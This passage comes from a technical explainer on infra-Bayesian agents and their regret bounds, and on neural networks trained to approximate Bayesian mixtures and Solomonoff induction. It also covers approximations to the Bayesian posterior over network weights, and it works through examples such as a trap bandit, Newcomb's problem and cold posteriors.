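The set must also contain the averages and limits of its members, and including these never changes the minimum. It must be normalised, so that a reward of 0 in every history has a worst-case expectation of 0, and likewise for 1. The full theory allows measures with negative parts, but these appear only in intermediate steps.

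When the agent observes an event L, it updates every a-measure:

(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to L, b + λ × the part of the expected reward that comes from histories outside L).

Restricting μ to L reduces its total weight to the probability μ gave to L, so a hypothesis that made the observation unlikely has less influence on later choices. The offset stores the reward the agent would have expected on the branches that did not happen. The agent then shifts and rescales the whole set to renormalise it. With a single a-measure, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

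### A coin and two environments

Kosoy and Appel explain the offset with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin and says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side shown and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of the two environments it is in.

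| Says on heads | Says on tails | Average in COPY | Average in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Before the flip, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. The coin then lands heads, which had a probability of one half in both environments. An agent that kept only the two conditional distributions would expect 1 or 0 from saying "heads", depending on the environment, and 0 or 1 from saying "tails". The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent would have no reason to keep to its plan.

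The update rule avoids this. Each environment keeps half its weight. The offset for COPY is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because the agent would have said "tails" on tails and earned 1. The offset for REVERSE HEADS is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Saying "heads" has a value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" has values of 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the flip, so the agent says "tails". Normalising subtracts 0.25 from every value and doubles the result, so the worst cases become 0 and 0.5 and their order stays the same.

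### Where the computation goes

The table also shows why planning takes a lot of computation. The best action on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another branch that never happened. If the agent would say "tails" on tails, its best reply to heads is "tails". If it would say "heads" on tails, its best reply to heads is "heads", because 0.25 is better than 0.

A Bayesian agent using expectimax can choose the best action after each history separately, working backwards from the end, but a general maximin planner has to compare whole policies. With two actions and two possible observations per step, an agent can face 1,023 different observation histories when choosing its actions over ten steps. That gives 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷, whereas expectimax goes through about a million histories of actions and observations.

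The sets can be just as large. If nature can choose between a low and a high probability for the next observation in each of those 1,023 situations, a fixed policy may face up to 2¹⁰²³ extreme distributions over complete histories. Some problems have a structure that makes it unnecessary to list them all. In a robust Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and nature picks its probabilities from a separate set for each state-action pair. A planner can then work backwards and take the worst case at every step. With finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, everything in the theory is computable, and the barrier is the amount of computation.

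### Learning with imprecise bandits

Most of the proven results concern how much experience an agent needs rather than how much computing time. Kosoy's 2024 thesis studies a version of the slot-machine problem in which each arm has a fixed but unknown set of outcome distributions. In each round, the outcome distribution can be any member of the chosen arm's set and can depend on everything that has happened so far.

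For example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema. Their total number of trips has a stable average, but the split between the two destinations changes unpredictably and may depend on the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average total and leaves the split to nature. Methods that assume fixed reward probabilities for each timing do not apply, and neither do methods for arbitrary opponents that require the reward to vary regularly with the timing.

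Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses still consistent with the data and selects the one with the highest worst-case reward. It plays the best arm under that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the list substantially, then discards the hypotheses that no longer fit. During this time, the agent either earns well or gets evidence that the selected hypothesis is wrong.

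Regret here means the shortfall from the best worst-case reward, not from what the best arm would have earned in the actual environment. Over N rounds it grows roughly as √N, so the average regret per round falls about tenfold when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold. If the gap between good and bad arms is clear enough, regret grows only as the logarithm of N.

The proof needs four assumptions:

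- Each set of distributions is defined by conditions on the average outcome.
- These conditions are equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply.
- A limited number of unknown parameters describes the hypotheses, and they enter the equations linearly.

The ban on inequalities is the most restrictive, since "this arm pays at least 0.4 on average" is an inequality. Kosoy reports that simple problems of this kind often have poor bounds, and proves a lower bound for a family whose hypotheses approach inequalities. In that limit, the regret in D dimensions grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). For 21 dimensions this is N^0.9, close to the linear regret of an agent that doesn't learn. The upper bound on regret also grows without limit as the angle between the equations and the boundary of the possible outcome distributions shrinks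 to zero. The analysis ignores computing time.

### Regret bounds for robust decisions

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends a general theory of learning by Dylan Foster and colleagues to hypotheses that are sets. The theory uses a decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent must risk losing on hypotheses that it cannot yet distinguish from its current estimate. If this loss shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of the estimation error, and the estimates are good enough, regret grows no faster than the number of rounds raised to some power less than one. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every positive power, no algorithm can achieve this.

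The estimates come from a prediction market, an idea taken partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has one bettor, and the market's odds serve as the prediction. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. A bettor whose hypothesis is true profits whenever the odds are far from what the hypothesis allows, but this cannot continue for long because the bettor's wealth cannot exceed the total. A pessimistic bettor profits if the market overestimates the agent's reward. With a million hypotheses, the market's total error, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, stays below about 19 with 99% probability, however many rounds it runs. This is close to what Bayesian updating achieves in realisable problems.

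A true hypothesis can be vague, and several can be true at once. If "this arm's reward is at least 0.4" and "this arm's reward is 0.7" both hold, an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis gets about 0.7. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore learn to exploit a regularity in a favorable environment if one of its hypotheses describes that regularity.

Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to Kosoy's linear bandits, where the bound now grows with the number of parameters instead of its square, and to robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps. There, apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most on the order of

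H × √(S³ × A × T).

They assume that the total expected reward per episode is at most about 1 under at least one environment that the hypothesis allows. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3) instead of √T, but depended less on the number of states. With both bounds on the same reward scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only after about S⁷ × A episodes for S states and A actions. With ten states and four actions, that is 40 million episodes.

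The algorithm is not computationally efficient because it treats a policy for a whole episode as a single action. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 10⁶⁰. Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach a regret on the order of √T.

Similar limits apply to prediction without actions. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), a learner may predict several labels at once. The prediction counts as correct if one of the labels occurs and the true hypothesis allows all of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, on the order of √N, or N, depending on the set of hypotheses.

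### The 2026 implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner. They restrict it to problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over from one step to the next.

The program stores each infradistribution as a list of its extreme points, like the corners of a polygon, because these are enough to determine the minimum. The update rule is linear, so it creates no new extreme points and the list does not grow with experience. The agent can combine hypotheses in an ordinary mixture, which averages them using prior weights, or in a Knightian mixture, which pools their extreme points without weights and takes the minimum over all of them. At each step the agent evaluates every policy on a fixed list and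 follows the one whose worst-case value is highest.

For slot machines, the program needs only the number of pulls and wins for each arm. In four two-armed problems with a single a-measure, its choices and regret were identical to those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

The next test used Knightian uncertainty. One arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism chose the probabilities afresh at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and would have done so even if the first had kept giving more. Its largest possible loss compared with the better arm is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per step, while an agent that always pulls the first arm can lose up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

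Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one corner of the allowed region, and some of these preferred the first arm. They acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the region would also have picked the second arm, which averages 0.6 to the first arm's 0.5. The comparison therefore shows only that Bayesian agents with some priors do badly. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that it needed only the ranges, with no prior over the values within them.

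### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem tests how an agent handles an environment that responds to its policy. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the opaque box earns $9 on average, and taking both earns $2. At 55% accuracy, the two choices earn the same on average. The agent took only the opaque box above this accuracy and both boxes below it, and its average reward matched the optimum. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach behaved optimally in several related puzzles.

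The 2020 theory handles predictors with the Nirvana trick. Each hypothesis includes a fixed prediction of the agent's policy, and the agent receives an enormous reward if it ever does something else. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it ignores hypotheses with wrong predictions and chooses as if the predictor were always right. The program in the 2026 test did not need the trick because it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and calculated the chance of each prediction directly from the policy.

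There was nothing to learn in this test and no Knightian uncertainty, so an ordinary agent that evaluated whole policies with the same formula would make the same choices. Causal decision theory, which treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed, recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, recommends taking one here, though Aryal and colleagues argue that it does so for the wrong reason.

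### The trap bandit

In the last experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent had to learn which of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. A "safe" world has no other payoffs. In a "risky" world, each pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The reported losses imply a chance of about 1% and runs of 100 steps. The agent had an ordinary prior over which arm pays more and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky.

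Aryal and colleagues compared an infra-Bayesian agent with two Bayesian agents, a greedy one that always took the action with the highest expected reward and one that used Thompson sampling.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
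| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian, because it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. This caution lowered its average reward, even counting the catastrophes. With a 1% chance of a risky world, the better-paying arm earns about 0.6 per pull and the other 0.3, so the agent gave up around 30 points per run.

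A Bayesian agent with an ordinary prior could have behaved in nearly the same way. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is worth about 10 points less per pull, while its advantage over the other arm is otherwise 0.4. A Bayesian agent that gives risky worlds a probability above about 4% therefore avoids the better-paying arm once it has identified which one it is. With a prior of 10%, it would have avoided most of the catastrophes in the risky setting and lost about as much as the infra-Bayesian agent in the safe one. The wrong prior in the experiment was 1%, which is below this threshold.

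Such matches follow from the minimax theorem of game theory. If an agent has finitely many policies and environments to consider and may randomise, the theorem guarantees that some ordinary prior makes the maximin policy optimal, though possibly tied with others. For COPY and REVERSE HEADS, this prior gives each environment a weight of one half. However, the prior depends on the rewards, so finding it requires solving the maximin problem. If nature can react to the whole history, the prior must also cover all of nature's possible strategies, which infra-Bayesian hypotheses are designed to avoid listing.

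The trap bandit does not test non-realisability, the fault that motivated the theory, because the true world was always among the Bayesian agents' hypotheses. The worst-performing agent gave it too little probability. A test would need an environment that none of the agent's precise hypotheses describes, as in the calling game, and some regularity that an infra-Bayesian agent could still learn. The arms with changing odds come closer, but there the agent had nothing to learn.

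Aryal and colleagues list the program's restrictions as finite outcomes, a-measures without negative parts and small sets of hypotheses. Continuous states, large sets of hypotheses and neural networks remain open problems, and decisions over several steps are work in progress. They also note that regret still grows linearly with time. This is consistent with Kosoy's √N bound, which uses a different measure of regret. In the test with changing odds, the agent has no regret relative to the guaranteed 0.4, but it loses up to 0.3 per step relative to the better arm for as long as it runs.

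## Neural networks trained to predict like a Bayesian mixture

Infra-Bayesian agents change the Bayesian mixture so that it no longer needs a complete model of the world. Deep learning instead approximates the predictions of the ordinary mixture with little computation. A neural network trained to predict the next symbol in sequences from many different sources has the lowest loss when its predictions are those of a Bayesian mixture over the sources, so nobody has to program Bayes' rule into it.

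The comparison to a Bayesian mixture applies to the network's predictions as it reads a new sequence with its weights fixed. A posterior over the weights is a separate Bayesian ideal, which deep learning researchers have mostly dropped.

### Why the mixture has the lowest loss

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explained the effect for networks with a memory. Training repeats three steps:

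1. Draw a task at random from a prior, for example a coin with a particular bias.
2. Let the task generate a sequence.
3. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce its log loss on that sequence.

The memory starts in the same state for every sequence and the input contains no task label, so the network has to infer the task from the symbols so far.

The tasks are the hypotheses of the mixture ξ, so w_k is the prior weight of task k and P_k(x) is the probability that it generates the sequence x. Write ρ(x) for the probability that the network gives to x. The network's average loss is

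L(ρ) = Σ(k) w_k Σ(x) P_k(x) × (−log ρ(x)) = Σ(x) ξ(x) × (−log ρ(x)).

Swapping the order of the two sums makes the task disappear, and only the mixture is left. Adding and subtracting log ξ(x) splits the result into two parts:

L(ρ) = Σ(x) ξ(x) × (−log ξ(x)) + Σ(x) ξ(x) × log(ξ(x) / ρ(x)).

The first sum is the entropy of ξ, which is the loss of a perfect predictor and does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between ξ and ρ, the average extra loss, in bits, from predicting with ρ instead of ξ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ and ξ give every sequence the same probability. Minimising log loss therefore pushes the network towards the mixture.

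The bag from the first section holds coins that land heads 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. For two flips of a coin drawn from it, the mixture gives two heads a probability of 0.295, two tails 0.295, and each of the mixed results 0.205. The table compares three predictors that all give heads a 50% chance on the first flip.

| Predictor | Probability that the second flip repeats the first | Average loss in bits | Excess over the mixture |
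|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | 0.59 | 1.977 | 0 |
| Ignores the first flip | 0.50 | 2.000 | 0.023 |
| Overreacts to the first flip | 0.80 | 2.142 | 0.165 |

Out of 1,000 training sequences, about 500 begin with heads, and about 295 of those continue with a second heads. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency, 295/500 = 0.59, which is also the probability Bayes' rule gives. The network never calculates how likely each type of coin is, because the training sequences already contain the right proportions.

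### Where the computation goes

Computing an exact mixture requires updating the weight of every hypothesis after every symbol. This is easy for three types of coin, and context-tree weighting (CTW) uses an algebraic shortcut for suffix trees, but most large sets of hypotheses have no such shortcut. A trained network makes each prediction in one pass through its layers, and the amount of computation in that pass does not depend on the number of hypotheses.

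Each training sequence comes from a single task, so training does not sum over hypotheses either. The sum is implicit in how often different sequences occur. The designer only needs a way to generate examples, which is often much easier than calculating how probable an example is under every hypothesis. This is called amortised inference, because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and every later prediction reuses the result.

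The computation moves to training, and a network of limited size, trained for a limited time, only approximates the mixture. It is also trained on few examples from improbable hypotheses. Suppose the tasks are random programs and training uses 64 million sequences, or about 2²⁶. A particular 26-bit program then comes up about once. A particular 40-bit program has a chance of about 1 in 17,000 of appearing at all, so the network can predict its output only if that output resembles the output of programs in the training data.

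### Tests against exact predictors

For some families of tasks, an efficient algorithm computes the exact mixture, so researchers can check whether a network has found it. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten coin flips. The bias of each coin was unknown, with every value equally likely. The exact prediction for heads is then

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2),

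which depends only on the numbers of heads and tails. There are 1,023 possible histories before one of the ten flips, but only 55 different pairs of counts. When Ortega and colleagues plotted the network's memory states, the states formed a grid very similar to the grid of counts. The network had thus learned to keep roughly the information that a Bayesian predictor needs.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) extended this comparison to simple slot-machine problems as well as prediction. The trained recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, and the internal states of the two also corresponded approximately.

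*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews the harder tests that followed. In one, the bias of the coin changed at unannounced times. An exact predictor must consider every way of dividing the sequence into segments. Recurrent networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models, came close to the exact algorithm's loss and quickly discarded their old estimate of the bias after a change. A network trained on sequences with change times drawn from one prior did worse on sequences with change times drawn from another, as the exact algorithm does when its prior is wrong.

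Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) made the most demanding comparison, against CTW, in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated 256-bit sequences from random suffix trees up to 24 levels deep. They trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences, and tested them on 6,000 new ones. The largest transformer matched CTW, and their predictions on individual sequences were almost indistinguishable. The largest LSTM, a recurrent network whose cells can store and erase information, also came close to optimal. Smaller networks did worse.

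All these experiments use problems that have a fast exact method, so that the network's predictions can be compared with the exact ones. They show that ordinary training can find a good approximation to a Bayesian calculation when a short one exists, but they cannot show how closely a network approximates a mixture that no known method can compute.

The match also depends on the test sequences resembling the training sequences. When Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the test to 1,024 bits, the transformers failed and the LSTMs degraded more gradually, whereas CTW works at any length. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the transformers failed because of how they encode positions, since training included no positions beyond 256. The log-loss identity does not guarantee a match on these longer sequences, because histories that never occur in training contribute nothing to the loss.

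### Prior-fitted networks

The same method works for data in tables. A prior-fitted network trains on artificial datasets that a program draws from a chosen prior. It reads a set of rows with known answers and predicts the answer for a new row. For example, given records of 200 patients and whether each recovered, it outputs a probability of recovery for the next patient in a single pass, without further training. The conventional approach would fit a new model to those records.

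Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced these networks in 2021. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, calls this approach's results on classification and regression remarkably strong. Noah Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a version for small tables, in *Nature* in 2025. TabPFN is probably the clearest case of a network trained to imitate a Bayesian mixture becoming a useful tool, and its main training used no real data.

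Much of the knowledge is in the prior, however. Bloem notes that researchers often think they need to tune the prior carefully so that the artificial tables resemble the ones people will use. The designers of the data generator therefore have a role like Schmidhuber's when he wrote the language for OOPS.

### Random programs as training data

If the tasks were instead all possible programs, Solomonoff's universal prior M would have the lowest loss. Since some programs never halt, Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled from a limited version of M. They used a programming language with seven instructions and ran each random program for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 output symbols. As these limits grow, the distribution of outputs approaches M.

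Most random programs print something dull, so Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled from a distribution that produced interesting programs 137 times as often. They proved that this preserves universality as long as every program keeps a positive probability and the probability of a program's text shrinks to zero as the text grows without end. The new distribution equals the universal prior of some other universal computer. Training data can therefore favour the kinds of pattern people care about, although changing the universal computer also changes the predictions when there is little data.

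Because no exact predictor is available for comparison here, Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction from the length of the program that generated each sequence, after removing instructions that obviously had no effect. Every network's loss was below this limit, although none had access to the programs. This shows that the networks learned substantially, but it is weak evidence that their predictions are close to M's. The limit counts only one program for each sequence, while M sums over all the programs that could have produced it, so the true loss of Solomonoff induction is lower by an unknown amount.

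Networks trained only on random programs were also slightly more accurate than chance on tasks they had not trained on, such as reversing a string.

Bloem used random neural networks instead of random programs. Bloem passes random characters through an LSTM with random weights, then feeds some of the output into another random LSTM, and so on, adding structure with each pass. Bloem proves that repeating this can reproduce whatever a universal computer prints within any fixed number of steps, but the weight given to these outputs shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows.

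A transformer trained on about 20 million of these sequences then predicted real text and code with no further training. On Wikipedia articles, a German book and two collections of program code, it did substantially better than a Markov model, which predicts each character from at most the previous five and learned its frequencies from the same 512 characters of context. Larger transformers did better than smaller ones. On most of the artificial tests, however, the Markov model predicted better. One of these tests repeatedly showed six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. A few lines of code would solve this, so a good approximation to M should have learned it quickly.

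Bloem also continued the training on Wikipedia text or Linux code. The network reached about the same final performance as one trained from scratch, but needed about a million fewer sequences. That does not count the 20 million artificial sequences from the first stage, so the method reduces total training only if many later tasks reuse that stage.

### Language models as Bayesian predictors

The log-loss identity also applies to language models, which are trained to predict the next token. Their "prior" is the mix of processes that produced the training text, and nobody can write it down or even say exactly what counts as one task. Whether a language model learns from its prompt as a Bayesian predictor would therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the evidence is mixed.

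One result in favour comes from data compression. A predictor with a log loss of n bits on a file can compress the file to about n bits. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size and audio to 21.0%, compared with 61.7% for the specialised image format PNG and 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The model must have picked up the patterns in the images and audio from its context. These figures leave out the size of the model itself. If it were included, Chinchilla would do far worse than PNG on a gigabyte of images. Many non-Bayesian methods also adapt to unfamiliar data to some degree, so compression alone cannot settle whether the model predicts like a Bayesian mixture.

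A sharper test uses a property that a Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data does not matter, as with flips of a single coin. Its current prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In the bag of coins, the mixture starts at 50% heads and moves to 59% after a head or 41% after a tail, and 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.5. A model that started at 50% and moved to 70% after a head or 50% after a tail would violate the property, because its next predictions would average 60%. According to Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, Fabian Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically violated it.

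Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a network that has reached the lowest possible loss, and real networks have not. This is correct, but it means that the theory alone cannot show that any particular model is Bayesian. The violation shows only that the models do not treat the data as a statistician would who knew that the order was irrelevant. They might still approximate a different mixture, such as one over sources that change as they produce data, which would fail the same test. Much of the text on the internet comes from sources like that.

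Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, hypothesized that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method, and discussed evidence for and against this. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, tested language models against a guarantee that a universal mixture must satisfy. They used 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, to predict streams of digits from a set of 177,591 programs. The benchmark was the KT estimator, the simple counting rule inside CTW.

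The log-loss bound guarantees that a mixture giving the KT estimator a weight of 0.10 never falls more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the bound settled at a deficit of 7 to 13 bits, while the others kept falling further behind.

A mixture that gives the KT estimator a weight between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 8,000 should show a gap that stops growing. A gap that grows forever would rule out every mixture that includes the estimator, and Solomonoff's mixture includes it because the estimator is computable. A test of 256 digits cannot exclude a later plateau, but a gap of 36.5 bits would already require the estimator's weight to be about one in a hundred billion. Part of the loss came from the models giving probability to continuations that none of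 the programs could produce, which a good mixture should learn to exclude after a few digits.

Zenil and colleagues also argue that minimising log loss cannot by itself produce Solomonoff induction, because it only fits the probabilities in the training data. The identity supports this, since minimising log loss leads to a mixture over the sources of the training data, weighted by how common they are. This is Solomonoff's mixture only if the data come from random programs. However, their results do not refute Young and Witbrock's hypothesis, which compares transformers with other existing methods. Transformers could still be the best available approximation to Solomonoff induction, even if they are a poor one.

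### Errors on rare tasks

Even a network with almost the lowest possible loss can predict some tasks very badly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider any predictor whose excess log loss over the mixture is at most η bits per sequence. They measure its error on a task by adding up, over all steps, the squared differences between its predicted probabilities and the true ones. For a task with prior weight w, the exact mixture's total error is at most on the order of log(1/w). The approximate predictor's total error can be as large as

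log(1/w) + η/w,

up to a constant factor. Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case.

For example, suppose a task has a weight of one in a million and always produces the same long sequence, whose opening symbols have a probability of one in a million under the mixture. Suppose also that after those symbols, the predictor assigns 50/50 odds to each of the next 10,000 bits. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss compared with the mixture. But only one training sequence in a million begins with those symbols, so the average loss rises by at most 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 bits. On the task itself, each 50/50 prediction has a squared error of ½, for a total of 5,000, while the exact mixture's total would be at most about 14.

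Under the universal prior, a task of complexity K has a weight of about 2^(−K), so a network with excess loss η can have extra error on the order of η × 2^K on that task. For a 40-bit task and η = 0.01, this is about 10¹⁰, while the exact Solomonoff predictor's total error is at most about 28. The same factor of 2^K makes Levin search slow. Amortised inference avoids this slowdown at prediction time, but guaranteeing good predictions on every 40-bit task would require an excess loss of around 10^(−12) bits.

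The extra squared error, averaged over tasks in proportion to their prior weights, is at most 0.69 × η, or 0.007 in the example. Li and Teng suggest that this explains how strong average benchmark scores can coexist with poor results on unusual tasks. A low average loss allows their worst case, but that does not mean trained networks behave this badly. A network that reuses what it learned on common tasks may do much better on rare ones.

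Li and Teng's theory also supports a simple remedy: adding more examples of the rare task to the training data. If the task with a weight of one in a million instead makes up 1% of the training sequences, and the excess loss is still 0.01 bits, the limit on its total error falls from about 7,600 to about 9. The guarantee for all the other tasks becomes slightly weaker. Adding examples only helps with tasks that someone has identified as important in advance.

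Applying the bound to a real language model requires knowing η, which can't be determined from the training loss alone. The measured loss is the mixture's entropy plus the excess. For two flips from the bag of coins, the entropy is 1.977 bits, and subtracting it from the loss gives the excess. But nobody knows the entropy of the mixture behind internet text. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) points out that neither a low training loss nor a good score on unrelated text establishes that η is small. It also extends the bound to agents that act, for which rarely tried actions can make the errors even larger.

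## Bayesian ideals that deep learning dropped or weakened

Ordinary training pushes a network towards the predictions of a Bayesian mixture, because the mixture has the lowest log loss. Deep learning has dropped or weakened three other Bayesian ideals. A fully Bayesian network would average over every possible setting of its weights, a Bayes-optimal explorer would take into account everything it might still learn, and an exact planner would go through every possible future. For finite problems, a program can compute all three to any desired accuracy, so the obstacle is the amount of computation they require.

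### The posterior over network weights

Training normally produces one setting of a network's weights, although many others may fit the data equally well and disagree about new cases. Suppose there are only two possible settings, and they are equally probable given the data. One gives a new photograph a 99% probability of showing a cat, and the other gives it 20%. The Bayesian prediction is the average, 59.5%, but someone who trained only the first network would be almost certain that the photograph shows a cat.

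Write w for the weights, D for the training data and p(w) for the prior, which is usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. The posterior and the prediction y for a new input x are

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D),

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) × p(w | D) dw.

The integral over a network's weights has no algebraic formula because the output depends on the weights in a complicated way. Calculating it numerically is also infeasible, since even the small image classifier ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and trying ten values of each would mean evaluating 10²⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ networks. Context-tree weighting avoids a similar sum because the two sides of a split in a tree are independent, but the weights of a network all interact.

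Researchers therefore use cheaper substitutes:

- The Laplace approximation trains a network as usual, then fits a bell curve around the final weights, using the curvature of the loss to set its width. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, note that it adds nothing to the cost of training and afterwards takes about as much computation as a few passes over the data.
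- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, usually a separate bell curve for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior in KL divergence.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Leaving it on afterwards and averaging several predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty.
- A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and averages the predictions.

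Laplace and variational methods usually cover only the region around a single solution. An ensemble includes several solutions, but only one point from each region. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* argues that these ensembles often come closer to the Bayesian ideal than explicitly Bayesian methods do.

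### Sampling the posterior at any cost

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried to find out what the exact Bayesian average would predict, however much computation it took, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where more probable settings are lower. The particle's position after a long slide is a new sample, and the average prediction over many samples approaches the exact average.

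Each small step of full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires a pass over all the training data. For a version of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one sample of the network's weights took 70,248 steps. Izmailov and colleagues did three runs of 290 samples each, about 61 million passes in total, spread over 512 specialised chips. Ordinary training of such a network takes about 200 passes.

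Together, the networks sampled with HMC had better accuracy and log loss than a deep ensemble on two datasets of photographs and one of film reviews. The ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference were, which supports the argument that ensembles approximate Bayesian inference well. But on photographs that had been blurred or otherwise corrupted, HMC did worst of all the methods tested. On the most corrupted ones, even a single ordinary network did better than HMC.

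Even this much sampling may not have reached the true posterior. On the CIFAR-10 test images, about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of agreement between the runs. But *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) analysed the same samples and found that accuracy on some kinds of corruption differed by up to 8% between runs, much more than it varied within a run. Each run had therefore probably explored a different region.

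### Cold posteriors

Better approximations are useful only if the exact posterior predicts well. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported that it often does not. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T and rescaled it. A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower one gives a sharper, "cold" posterior. If two settings of the weights have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 changes these to 0.983 and 0.017. Bayes' rule would give the same result if each training example appeared ten times and the prior were narrower.

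For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, but sharpening it to temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved both accuracy and log loss. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had sharpened the posterior, two of them by accident. Researchers using variational inference had similarly reduced the weight of the term that keeps the solution near the prior, sometimes to as little as 0.00001.

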